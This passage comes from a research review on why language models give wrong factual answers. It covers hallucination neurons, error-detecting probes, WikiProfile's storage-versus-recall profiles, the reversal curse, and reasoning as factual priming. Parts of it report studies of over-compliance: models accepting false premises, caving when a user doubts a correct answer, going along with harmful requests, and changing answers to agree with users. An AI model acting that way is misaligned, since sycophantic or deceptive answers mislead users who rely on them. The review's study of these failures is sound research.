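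The high scores in that column may also partly reflect differences in wording. The only right response to a question about a made-up medicine is to say that it doesn't exist or to decline, so the test presumably compared invented answers with corrections and refusals, which are worded very differently. In Mistral-7B, even randomly chosen neurons were enough to distinguish them 81 per cent of the time.

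### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model was running. They suspected that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, and tested this in four ways. The first test used questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers. The second supplied a passage with false information, for example about Marie Curie, and measured how often the model followed it. In the third, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The fourth measured how often the model went along with harmful requests.

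Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests, and more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. In the smallest model, however, giving in to a doubtful user became more common at first and then less common as the factor increased, perhaps because strong amplification pushes the hidden states outside their normal range.

These results connect factual errors to completion pressure. A neuron that makes a model more likely to accept a false premise could also make it more likely to name a birthplace it has not stored. The neuron would then be a shared cause of answering instead of declining, but the answers could still be wrong for different reasons.

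However, none of the four tests measured how often a model answers plain factual questions incorrectly. Users also often want a model to follow a supplied passage, so more compliance on that test is not clearly a fault. Gao and colleagues say that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control errors while keeping the model useful.

They also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance, and later training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors originate in pretraining. They also complicate the over-compliance account, because base models have not been trained to follow or refuse requests. The neurons may originally signal something simpler, such as a lack of stored information matching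 the question, which later training then links to compliance.

### Do the neurons work in other domains?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained a separate hallucination classifier in each of six domains and tested it on all six. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions per domain. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The drop was at least 0.16 in every model. They conclude that errors do not share a single mechanism with one signature in the network.

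The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because changing the domain also changed the task. The last column below shows the average result for the classifiers trained on the other five domains.

| Domain | What the model had to do | Same-domain classifier (AUROC) | Other classifiers (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Law | Identify what a court held | 0.80 | 0.60 |
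| Finance | Label the sentiment of a phrase | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science | Answer school science questions | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Morality | Judge everyday conduct | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Code | Detect a security flaw | 0.59 | 0.52 |

When a model misjudges the tone of a sentence or overlooks a flaw in code, it has not failed to recall a fact. It would be surprising if such mistakes had the same signature as a wrong birthplace, so the absence of a shared signature is weak evidence about whether factual errors have several mechanisms.

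The exceptions also suggest that transfer depends on the task. Classifiers transferred fairly well between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, and about 0.85 in Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains use structured reasoning. But both tests are multiple choice, and the shared answer format could explain the result just as well.

Some classifiers did worse than chance in a new domain. In a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement, so the activity associated with errors in code was associated with correct answers about morality. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence of opposing mechanisms, but a bias towards one answer could produce the same reversal. If a model answered "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morality, a neuron that responds to the word "yes" would predict errors in the first test and correct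 answers in the second. Some of the comparisons also use as few as 26 examples.

When they tried to control errors by switching off the selected neurons in three models, the error rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Tripling the neurons' activations changed it even less. They see the neurons as markers of error that have little causal influence on it. This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance instead of accuracy.

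Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, provide a fairer test of transfer because they kept the task the same. They used three sets of short factual questions with Gemma 3 4B, and repeated much of the work on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of that model. These are the AUROCs for Gemma:

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedicine | Tested on Google queries |
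|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Biomedicine | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Google queries | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The average is 0.83 within a dataset and 0.73 across datasets. This drop of 0.10 is less than half the drop Vaddi and Vaddi found, as one would expect if much of theirs came from changing the task. But the studies also differ in other ways, notably that Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, which makes errors easier to detect.

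A detector with a good AUROC may still need a different cut-off between "correct" and "wrong" for new questions. With its original cut-off, the biomedical classifier did no better than guessing on trivia or Google queries.

### Similar detectors can use different neurons

The neurons that Cavus and colleagues found varied more across datasets than the detectors' success suggests. The lists for trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons. The lists for biomedicine and Google queries shared none, yet the Google-query classifier scored 0.81 on biomedical errors.

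This is possible because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Of the 22 neurons on Gemma's three lists, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When several neurons are correlated, the penalty on weights favours keeping one and dropping the others, and small chance differences in the data can decide which one stays. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced lists that shared only about half to two-thirds of their neurons. With a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons still ranked at the top.

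Different lists are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. Vaddi and Vaddi's lists were also unstable, overlapping by less than half on average when only the random seed changed.

Cavus and colleagues also switched off the nine trivia neurons, which reduced Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant drop. They take this to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect as a group, even though no individual neuron is uniquely important. Switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the drop may not be specific to those nine.

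Another problem is that switching off the neurons lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it if the neurons caused errors. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong. A less compliant model that refused more often would then score lower, as the over-compliance account predicts. Another possibility is that switching off the neurons damaged the model's general ability, which Cavus and colleagues did not test.

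### What transfer can show about mechanism

There was a similar dispute earlier about probes on hidden states. Researchers had trained such probes on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, and hoped the probes had found a general signal of truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained this way averaged close to chance accuracy on eight other datasets.

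Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran a broader test with ten datasets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their probes worked best at the tokens of the answer, which is why Gao and colleagues later measured neurons there. Most of the probes also did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat a measure of confidence that needs no probe, the lowest score that the model gave to any token in its answer. There was therefore little sign of a universal signal of truth separate from confidence.

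Probes did transfer between tasks that call for similar skills. They worked across three datasets that require the model to recall facts: TriviaQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, and a set about film roles. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent truth differently for different skills. Factual errors could still share a signal, since most of the failures were between fact recall and other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

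If a probe trained to detect errors on one set of factual questions fails on another, the errors may still share a mechanism. A probe learns whatever best separates the correct and incorrect answers in its training data. Suppose all errors share a weak signal, but errors about trivia also tend to involve obscure names. A probe trained on trivia may rely on obscurity, then fail on questions about famous people even though those errors also carry the shared signal.

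The results also depend on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that judged simple factual statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near zero. In the middle layers, they judged both kinds well. A researcher who looked only at an early layer might have concluded that the model represents truth differently for negated statements.

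*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a general direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer. The paper tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these types worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on answers the model had changed to agree with a user. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones. The result bears on how to interpret failed transfer, but the experiments used statements the model read and lies it told, so they do not directly measure ordinary factual errors.

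A probe that detects every kind of error does not prove that they share a mechanism either. For example, a storage failure might raise one number in the hidden state, x, from 0 to 1, while an association error does the same to an unrelated number, y. A probe that measures only x would miss every association error, but one that measures x + y would catch both kinds. A probe trained on many kinds of error at once can easily learn such a sum.

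Steering results are another reason for caution. When Ying and colleagues pushed the hidden state along a specialised direction, the model became more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing along the general direction slightly reduced this relative confidence. They suggest that the general direction may play no part in producing truthful answers, even though a probe can read truth from it.

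Comparing the angles between probes does not settle the matter. Hidden states in this model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100, so two probes can differ greatly in directions that make no difference to their predictions. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, a matrix that records how the test data vary:

similarity of probes a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

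This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle. A wide angle between two directions may therefore be weak evidence that probes will transfer poorly.

Another problem is that these studies group errors by dataset, subject or task, and any one dataset can contain errors with several causes. If storage failures made up the same large share of the errors in trivia and in biomedicine, a detector that worked only on storage failures would score equally well on both. It would appear to transfer perfectly, even though it did no better than chance on errors with other causes.

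Orgad and colleagues found that some answer patterns were much easier to detect than others within a single dataset, TriviaQA. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to identify different patterns in them. The probes identified questions that had produced more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The weaker result resembles the difficulty with association errors, though a repeated wrong answer can have other causes. A more direct test would be to train a detector on errors with one known cause and try it on errors with another, using the same form of question for both.

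### How much the question gives away

A detector can also succeed without using information about the model's knowledge. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a detector can score well by recognising history questions. Questions with two options are easier to get right by chance, so recognising them also helps. Faulty answer keys create another shortcut. For example, a dataset may list only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field and mark other correct answers wrong.

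Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much such clues can explain. They gave only the question to a small language model with about 23 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The small model has no access to Llama's hidden states and stores few facts of its own, so any success must come mostly from the question.

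The table compares this with a probe on Llama's hidden state just before it answers. For the controlled versions, the researchers removed two-option questions, tested on subjects absent from training, or did both.

| Dataset | Version | Question only (AUROC) | Probe on Llama (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.68 | 0.81 |
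| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka | Both controls | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | Original | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain (long answers) | New subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, a set of simple facts about subjects and their attributes, the probe scores 0.89, only 0.06 better than a classifier with no access to the model. On new subjects its score drops to 0.70, but its lead over that classifier doubles to about 0.12. The probe therefore detected something about Llama itself, though much less than the 0.89 suggests. Kazei's baselines led to a similar reduction for probes that predict refusals.

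Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over the question-only score as the part that comes from the model's own state. This is only approximate, because AUROCs are not additive and the information in the question overlaps with the information in the model's state. An obscure name in the question, for instance, gives the detector a shortcut but is also a real reason why the model may lack the fact. When the question-only score is high, a detector can still be useful, but we cannot infer from its accuracy that the hidden states contain a signature of error.

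Question difficulty could explain the evidence on both sides of the argument about H-neurons. A classifier that has learned to recognise difficult questions may transfer from trivia to biomedicine because both contain obscure names, and fail on moral judgement because difficulty there looks different. It could produce both results without detecting the process that caused the error. Gao and colleagues' random neurons are a partial control because they also respond to the question. However, a few random neurons capture far less of the question's content than a model built to summarise text.

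### Two sources of evidence about an answer

Once the model has answered, a probe can use the answer as well as the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that information about whether an answer is correct reaches probes in two ways. They tested 12 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions.

They identified the key words in each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They then blocked attention from all later tokens to these words, in every layer up to the one that the probe reads. If this reversed the probe's prediction, they called the case question-anchored. Otherwise they called it answer-anchored. The probe's estimate changed sharply in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words from the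 question had much less effect.

The researchers defined the groups by whether the prediction changed, so part of the contrast between them follows from the definition. Two other experiments also support the distinction. In one, they replaced the key words in questions the model had answered correctly with those from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction reversed much more often in question-anchored cases. In the other, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. Predictions for answer-anchored cases stayed almost the same, so the probe must have been using something in the answer.

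It is unclear what that something is. If a model answers a question about Edda Rosvall with "Stockholm", the answer may look like a common guess regardless of the question, while the name of a small town might look more like a recalled fact.

Question-anchored cases were more often correct and involved better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that probes rely on the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on the answer alone when it does not. Cheang and colleagues similarly divide errors by how much they depend on the subject.

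The pattern could also come from how the question-anchored group is defined. If a probe tends to predict "wrong" whenever it receives no information from the question, blocking the question could reverse only its predictions of "right", and the group would then consist mostly of correct answers. Using only correct answers in the replacement experiment reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the probe may have misjudged some of them from the start.

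The distinction helps in practice. One method trained a separate probe for each group and combined them using a third probe that estimates which group a case belongs to. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC on Google queries from 0.70 to 0.75. Adjusting the attention between answer and question raised it to 0.79. Combining two ordinary probes added only about 0.01, so the improvement did not come just from having more probes.

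However, the two pathways describe how a detector gets its evidence, and each contains both right and wrong answers. Errors with the same cause could produce different signals, and a probe might not distinguish errors with different causes. The study is good evidence against a single signal of correctness, but it does not show that errors have two mechanisms.

### Features for particular mistakes

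Sparse autoencoders offer a more specific kind of signature. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, searched Gemma 2 9B for features that push it towards a particular wrong answer. Each feature received the score

activation × (push towards the wrong answer − push towards the right answer)

They looked in layers 23 to 35 of 42, where the difference between right and wrong answers grew about twentyfold, and kept the 100 features with the highest scores. Among the top 50, they found four that seemed to stand for recognisable mistakes. One was active when the model gave the year 1993 instead of the correct year, and another when it gave a number that was off by a few units. The other two were active when the model confused people, such as Tesla and Edison or Tolkien and Rowling. Of the ten examples that activated each feature most strongly, at least nine were errors.

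These features may be less specific to error than they seem. The score is higher for features that promote the wrong word, so the first feature may just represent the year 1993 and also be active when 1993 is correct. The researchers also chose the four features because they were active mostly on errors. The groups reflect what the wrong answer contains, which is a poor guide to its cause. A wrong year could come from a missing fact or from a strong association with another event.

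The same study also supports a general detector. One classifier that used all 100 features had an AUROC of 0.93 on a test set split evenly between numerical errors and confusions of names, and 0.80 on TriviaQA, which was not in its training data. An older probe fell from 0.79 to 0.64 on the same two tests, so how well a signal transfers depends partly on how researchers extract it. But a classifier with 100 inputs can add up separate signals for separate mistakes, like the detector that reads x + y. To learn whether the features cause those mistakes, Chen and colleagues would need to switch each one off and check whether only the matching kind of error disappears.

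## Behavioural tests of whether a fact is missing or only not recalled

The detector studies grouped errors by dataset or by the content of the wrong answer, and neither grouping shows whether the model had stored the right answer. Researchers can test this by asking for the same fact in several ways and comparing the results. The method needs no access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial models, which are much larger than the models in most of the circuit studies.

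### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues ran a large test of this kind with their benchmark, WikiProfile, which contains 2,150 facts. Each fact links two things named in a Wikipedia article. For example, an article on Oasis might state that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The band is the subject, because the article names it first, and the club is the object. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?").

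A model answered each question eight times, and a second model graded the answers:

question score = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A score above 0.5 is a pass. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count either way, so the benchmark measures access to facts and reveals little about abstention.

A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of two tests that imitate its training text. In one, the model receives the article until just before the object appears, typically about 100 words, and must continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence. A fact is *known* if the model passes all four ordinary questions about it, two direct and two reverse, without seeing the article. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other uses everyday language.

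Calderon and colleagues call reasoning at length before answering "thinking". They switched it off for the encoding tests, because a model might otherwise work out a fact that it had not stored. They tested knowledge both with and without it, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
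| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

An encoding failure is the same as a storage failure. In the last profile, the model may have derived the answer from other facts or guessed it, or the encoding tests may have missed a fact the model had stored.

### What models store and what they recall

The 13 models, from Google and OpenAI, produced more than 4 million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the models. The Gemma 3 models are open models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters.

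| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 | 15 | 11 | 2 | <1 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 18 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 9 | 32 | 23 | <1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 4 | 29 | 57 | <1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | <1 | 13 | 85 | <1 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but could not recall 26 per cent of the facts, and GPT-5 34 per cent. With thinking, they still failed on 11 to 12 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro never got right were recall failures, whereas about the same proportion were storage failures for the smallest Gemma model.

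The mix of causes therefore changes with the model. Most of the circuit and detector studies used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the Gemma models in that range had failed to store between a third and five-sixths of these facts. Leading commercial models have usually stored facts this prominent, so the smaller models' errors may be a poor guide to theirs.

Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemma suggest that recall improves with model size, although they also conclude that making a model larger improves storage but not necessarily recall. Between the smallest and the largest model, recall failures fell from about 91 to 41 per cent of encoded facts. They rose from 13 to 32 per cent of all facts, but the largest model had encoded more than five times as many facts.

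Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, but of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63 per cent of the rare ones and 85 per cent of the popular ones. The gap in encoding was much wider in Gemma 3 4B, so a small model may never have stored facts that a large one has stored but often fails to recall. This may help to reconcile the result with that of Cheang and colleagues, who found that almost all of Llama-3-8B's errors on unpopular subjects looked like guesses made without relevant information.

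### Asking the question backwards

A model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to answer which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this weakness in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and prompted for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

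The effect was milder in WikiProfile, perhaps because real articles often mention a fact in both directions. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74 per cent. On multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

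A correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that the model has a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and recall the club, which is the direction it learned, and it can reject the other bands in the same way.

Studies of training also suggest that part of the problem is what the model stores. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once in reverse order with names kept intact. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning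 method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

A one-way link can count as a storage failure or a recall failure, depending on how we define a fact. If "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" is a single fact, the model has stored it but cannot recall it from one direction, which is a recall failure. If each direction is a separate fact, one of them is missing, which is a storage failure. The encoding tests cannot be used to choose between these definitions, because the object is the answer in both tests and so they cover only the direct link.

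### Does a long context prove that the fact was stored?

The article text is meant to help the model retrieve what it has stored, but it may also contain clues that help it guess. In one WikiProfile example, the model is given an article about Love and Money, a band formed in Glasgow in 1985 by three former members of the group Friends Again, and is then asked to name the bassist. The names and dates could help the model recall a stored answer, but they would also help a well-informed model guess Bobby Paterson even if it had never read that he was the bassist.

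Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the context gave away. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14 per cent of the facts when given the same contexts, which also suggests that guessing was not easy. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues, so some of the 95 to 98 per cent may still be good guesses. Running the encoding tests on articles about events after a model's training data ends would measure this, because the model could pass only by using clues. *On the Tip of the Tongue* has a related control, which compares the right first token with wrong ones that begin answers of the same type and similar prior probability, so a correction cannot come merely from a push towards the right type of answer.

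The definitions also make recall look worse than storage, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four knowledge questions correctly. Suppose a model had an 80 per cent chance of passing any single test or question, and the results were independent. It would pass at least one encoding test 96 per cent of the time and all four knowledge questions only 41 per cent of the time. The benchmark would report a large recall problem even though every question was equally hard. Real results for the same fact are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

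The reverse questions account for much of the remaining gap. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65 per cent of the facts it had encoded, but passed both direct questions for 83 per cent. Counting only direct questions therefore lowers its rate of failed recall from about 35 to 17 per cent. A user who asks where Oasis first played has little need for the model to answer the reverse question too. The 17 per cent is the better estimate of how often GPT-5, when answering without thinking, fails a direct question about a fact it has apparently stored.

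The wording of a question affected success less than its direction did. Across 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions worded closely to the article and those in everyday language. These tests compared overall success rates, so a model could still pass one wording and fail the other for particular facts. Methods that re-ask a question in other words rely on this possibility. The main results also held under a much stricter pass mark. At a threshold of 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

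Models are more likely to have stored the facts in WikiProfile than most other facts, because developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, other websites copy it, and WikiProfile draws on the opening summaries of articles. A model would be much less likely to have stored the birthplace of Edda Rosvall, mentioned once in a local newspaper. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the 6,000 specialist questions in AA-Omniscience correctly. WikiProfile cannot show how many of the errors were storage failures, and the proportion could be much higher than for Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to other sources.

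### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking can help a model answer even questions that need no chain of deductions, such as where Oasis first played. In models trained to think, it recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and fewer than 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take the difference as a sign that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts and seldom derives new ones.

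That comparison partly reflects how the facts were selected. A fact counts as not encoded only if the model failed even when given a long context, so facts in that group should be hard to work out by any method. For Gemini 3 Pro, the group also contains only about 40 facts.

When they thought before answering, models trained to think gave the right answer more reliably across the eight attempts. If thinking had just made their answers more varied, so that the right one turned up more often by luck, they should have become less consistent. The 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer. The benefit may therefore depend on training, though the model families differ in many other ways.

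Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular ones by 11. It also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models answer factual questions. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the parameters were the same with and without it. They asked 2,000 questions from two datasets, sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning helped at every number of attempts, and the benefit often grew with more attempts. It therefore brought out answers that were very unlikely without it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, but this result is tentative because relatively few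 questions were labelled as complex.

One explanation is that writing more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
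| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Its own reasoning, keeping only traces whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The filler produced at least three-quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so the length of the filler mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Over many attempts, no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

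The content of the reasoning explains much of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better than with filler of similar length. They call this factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Without reasoning, for example, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. (This example also involves counting, so it is not a pure case of recall.)

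The reasoning also tended to list candidate answers, which may explain why thinking helps with reverse questions. For example, a model that cannot recall Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk could list Manchester bands and recall where each one started.

Priming can also mislead, because the model supplies the related facts itself and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each reasoning trace using a model with web search. On EntityQuestions, 71 per cent of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 32 per cent of traces with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41 and 26 per cent. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The relationship was much weaker but remained, with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that false facts made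 no difference. They did not insert false facts to see whether the answer changed, so some other fault in a trace could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

Discarding the traces with false facts raised accuracy by about 3 points (last row of the table). A system that can search the web to check every intermediate fact could usually look up the answer instead. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward reasoning that recalls facts correctly.

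### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Even 100 attempts may not bring out a stored fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold what they call hidden knowledge, meaning that a model's internal activity distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. For each question, they measured knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

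If one right answer outscores 90 of 100 wrong ones, K is 0.9. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that reads the model's hidden states as it processes the question and answer. If the probe gives a higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

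The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best outside measure. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to vary greatly between models.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer by hand. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. If there were 100 different wrong answers, a random score would put the right one first only about once in 101 questions.

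These cases are hard to explain as pure storage failures, but they do not show that the model could have retrieved the answer unaided. The probe reads hidden states that already include the proposed answer, so it measures recognition, much like the multiple-choice questions in WikiProfile. It was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, so it may have learned what a typical right answer looks like, or combined weak evidence in a way the model never does.

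Repeated sampling cannot recover all of a model's hidden knowledge. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers gave a relative gain in accuracy of 12 per cent over the model's usual answer. A further gain of 40 per cent was out of reach because the right answers never appeared among the samples. Better selection cannot help with those questions, but changing how the model retrieves facts, as thinking seems to do, might.

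### Tracing errors back to the training text or to reasoning

An audit can look for the source of an error in the training text instead of testing the model. *HALoGEN* (2025) does this for tasks including biographies, scientific references and computer code. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, the benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine areas, with automatic checkers that split each response into separate claims and verify them. The HALoGEN researchers collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and divided the errors into three types, according to whether the training data contained the correct fact, it contained the false claim, or the model had apparently made the claim up.

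Auditing the training data can reveal copied falsehoods, which WikiProfile is not designed to find. But the presence of a fact in the data does not show that the model stored it. Suppose one article gave Kalmar as Rosvall's birthplace and the model answered "Stockholm". The audit would find the correct fact, but the model might have stored it and failed to recall it, or never retained it. Finding a false claim in the data is also inconclusive, because the model could have arrived at a common falsehood by guessing. *HALoGEN* lists the difficulty of tracing errors to training data among its limitations.

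In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) report that physicians attributed 64 to 72 per cent of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* urges caution because the finding comes from one study and one set of test material.

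The figure is also a poor estimate of errors in recalling facts. In the physicians' audit that Kim and colleagues describe, models received 20 published case reports and had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis. One annotator marked a response as wrong because it left out the patient's earlier gastric bypass. The operation was in the supplied report, so the model did not need to retrieve it from its parameters. The seven annotators often disagreed about the type of error, with an average agreement of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

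If a model fails to recall that two drugs interact, its argument for prescribing both may look like bad reasoning, even to a careful physician, who sees only the response. Asking the model directly about the interaction, with and without helpful context, would show whether it had the fact.

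## Experiments on wrong answers drawn out by the prompt or the text so far

Researchers can also test completion pressure by starting from a fact that a model gives reliably and changing the prompt until the model gets it wrong. The model has the fact, and only the surrounding text has changed. Pressure should cause errors mainly on facts the model barely recalls if it merely exposes weak recall, but also on facts the model recalls well if it is a cause in its own right.

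### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues built such a test in 2024 from two sets of short questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the second of which consists of real Google queries. They used the base versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. After three solved examples, each model answered each question six times, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the answer key and as unknown if none did, and they left out the cases in between.

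They then asked the known questions again after one of four kinds of opening text. The first was an instruction to be factual and precise. The second was a request for help in the voice of a particular character. The third was a story, with typos, about a weak student called Bob who needs only half marks and can gain by guessing. The last was a set of three questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

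| Opening text | Known trivia questions answered wrongly | Known Google queries answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Character's voice | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Story about Bob | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

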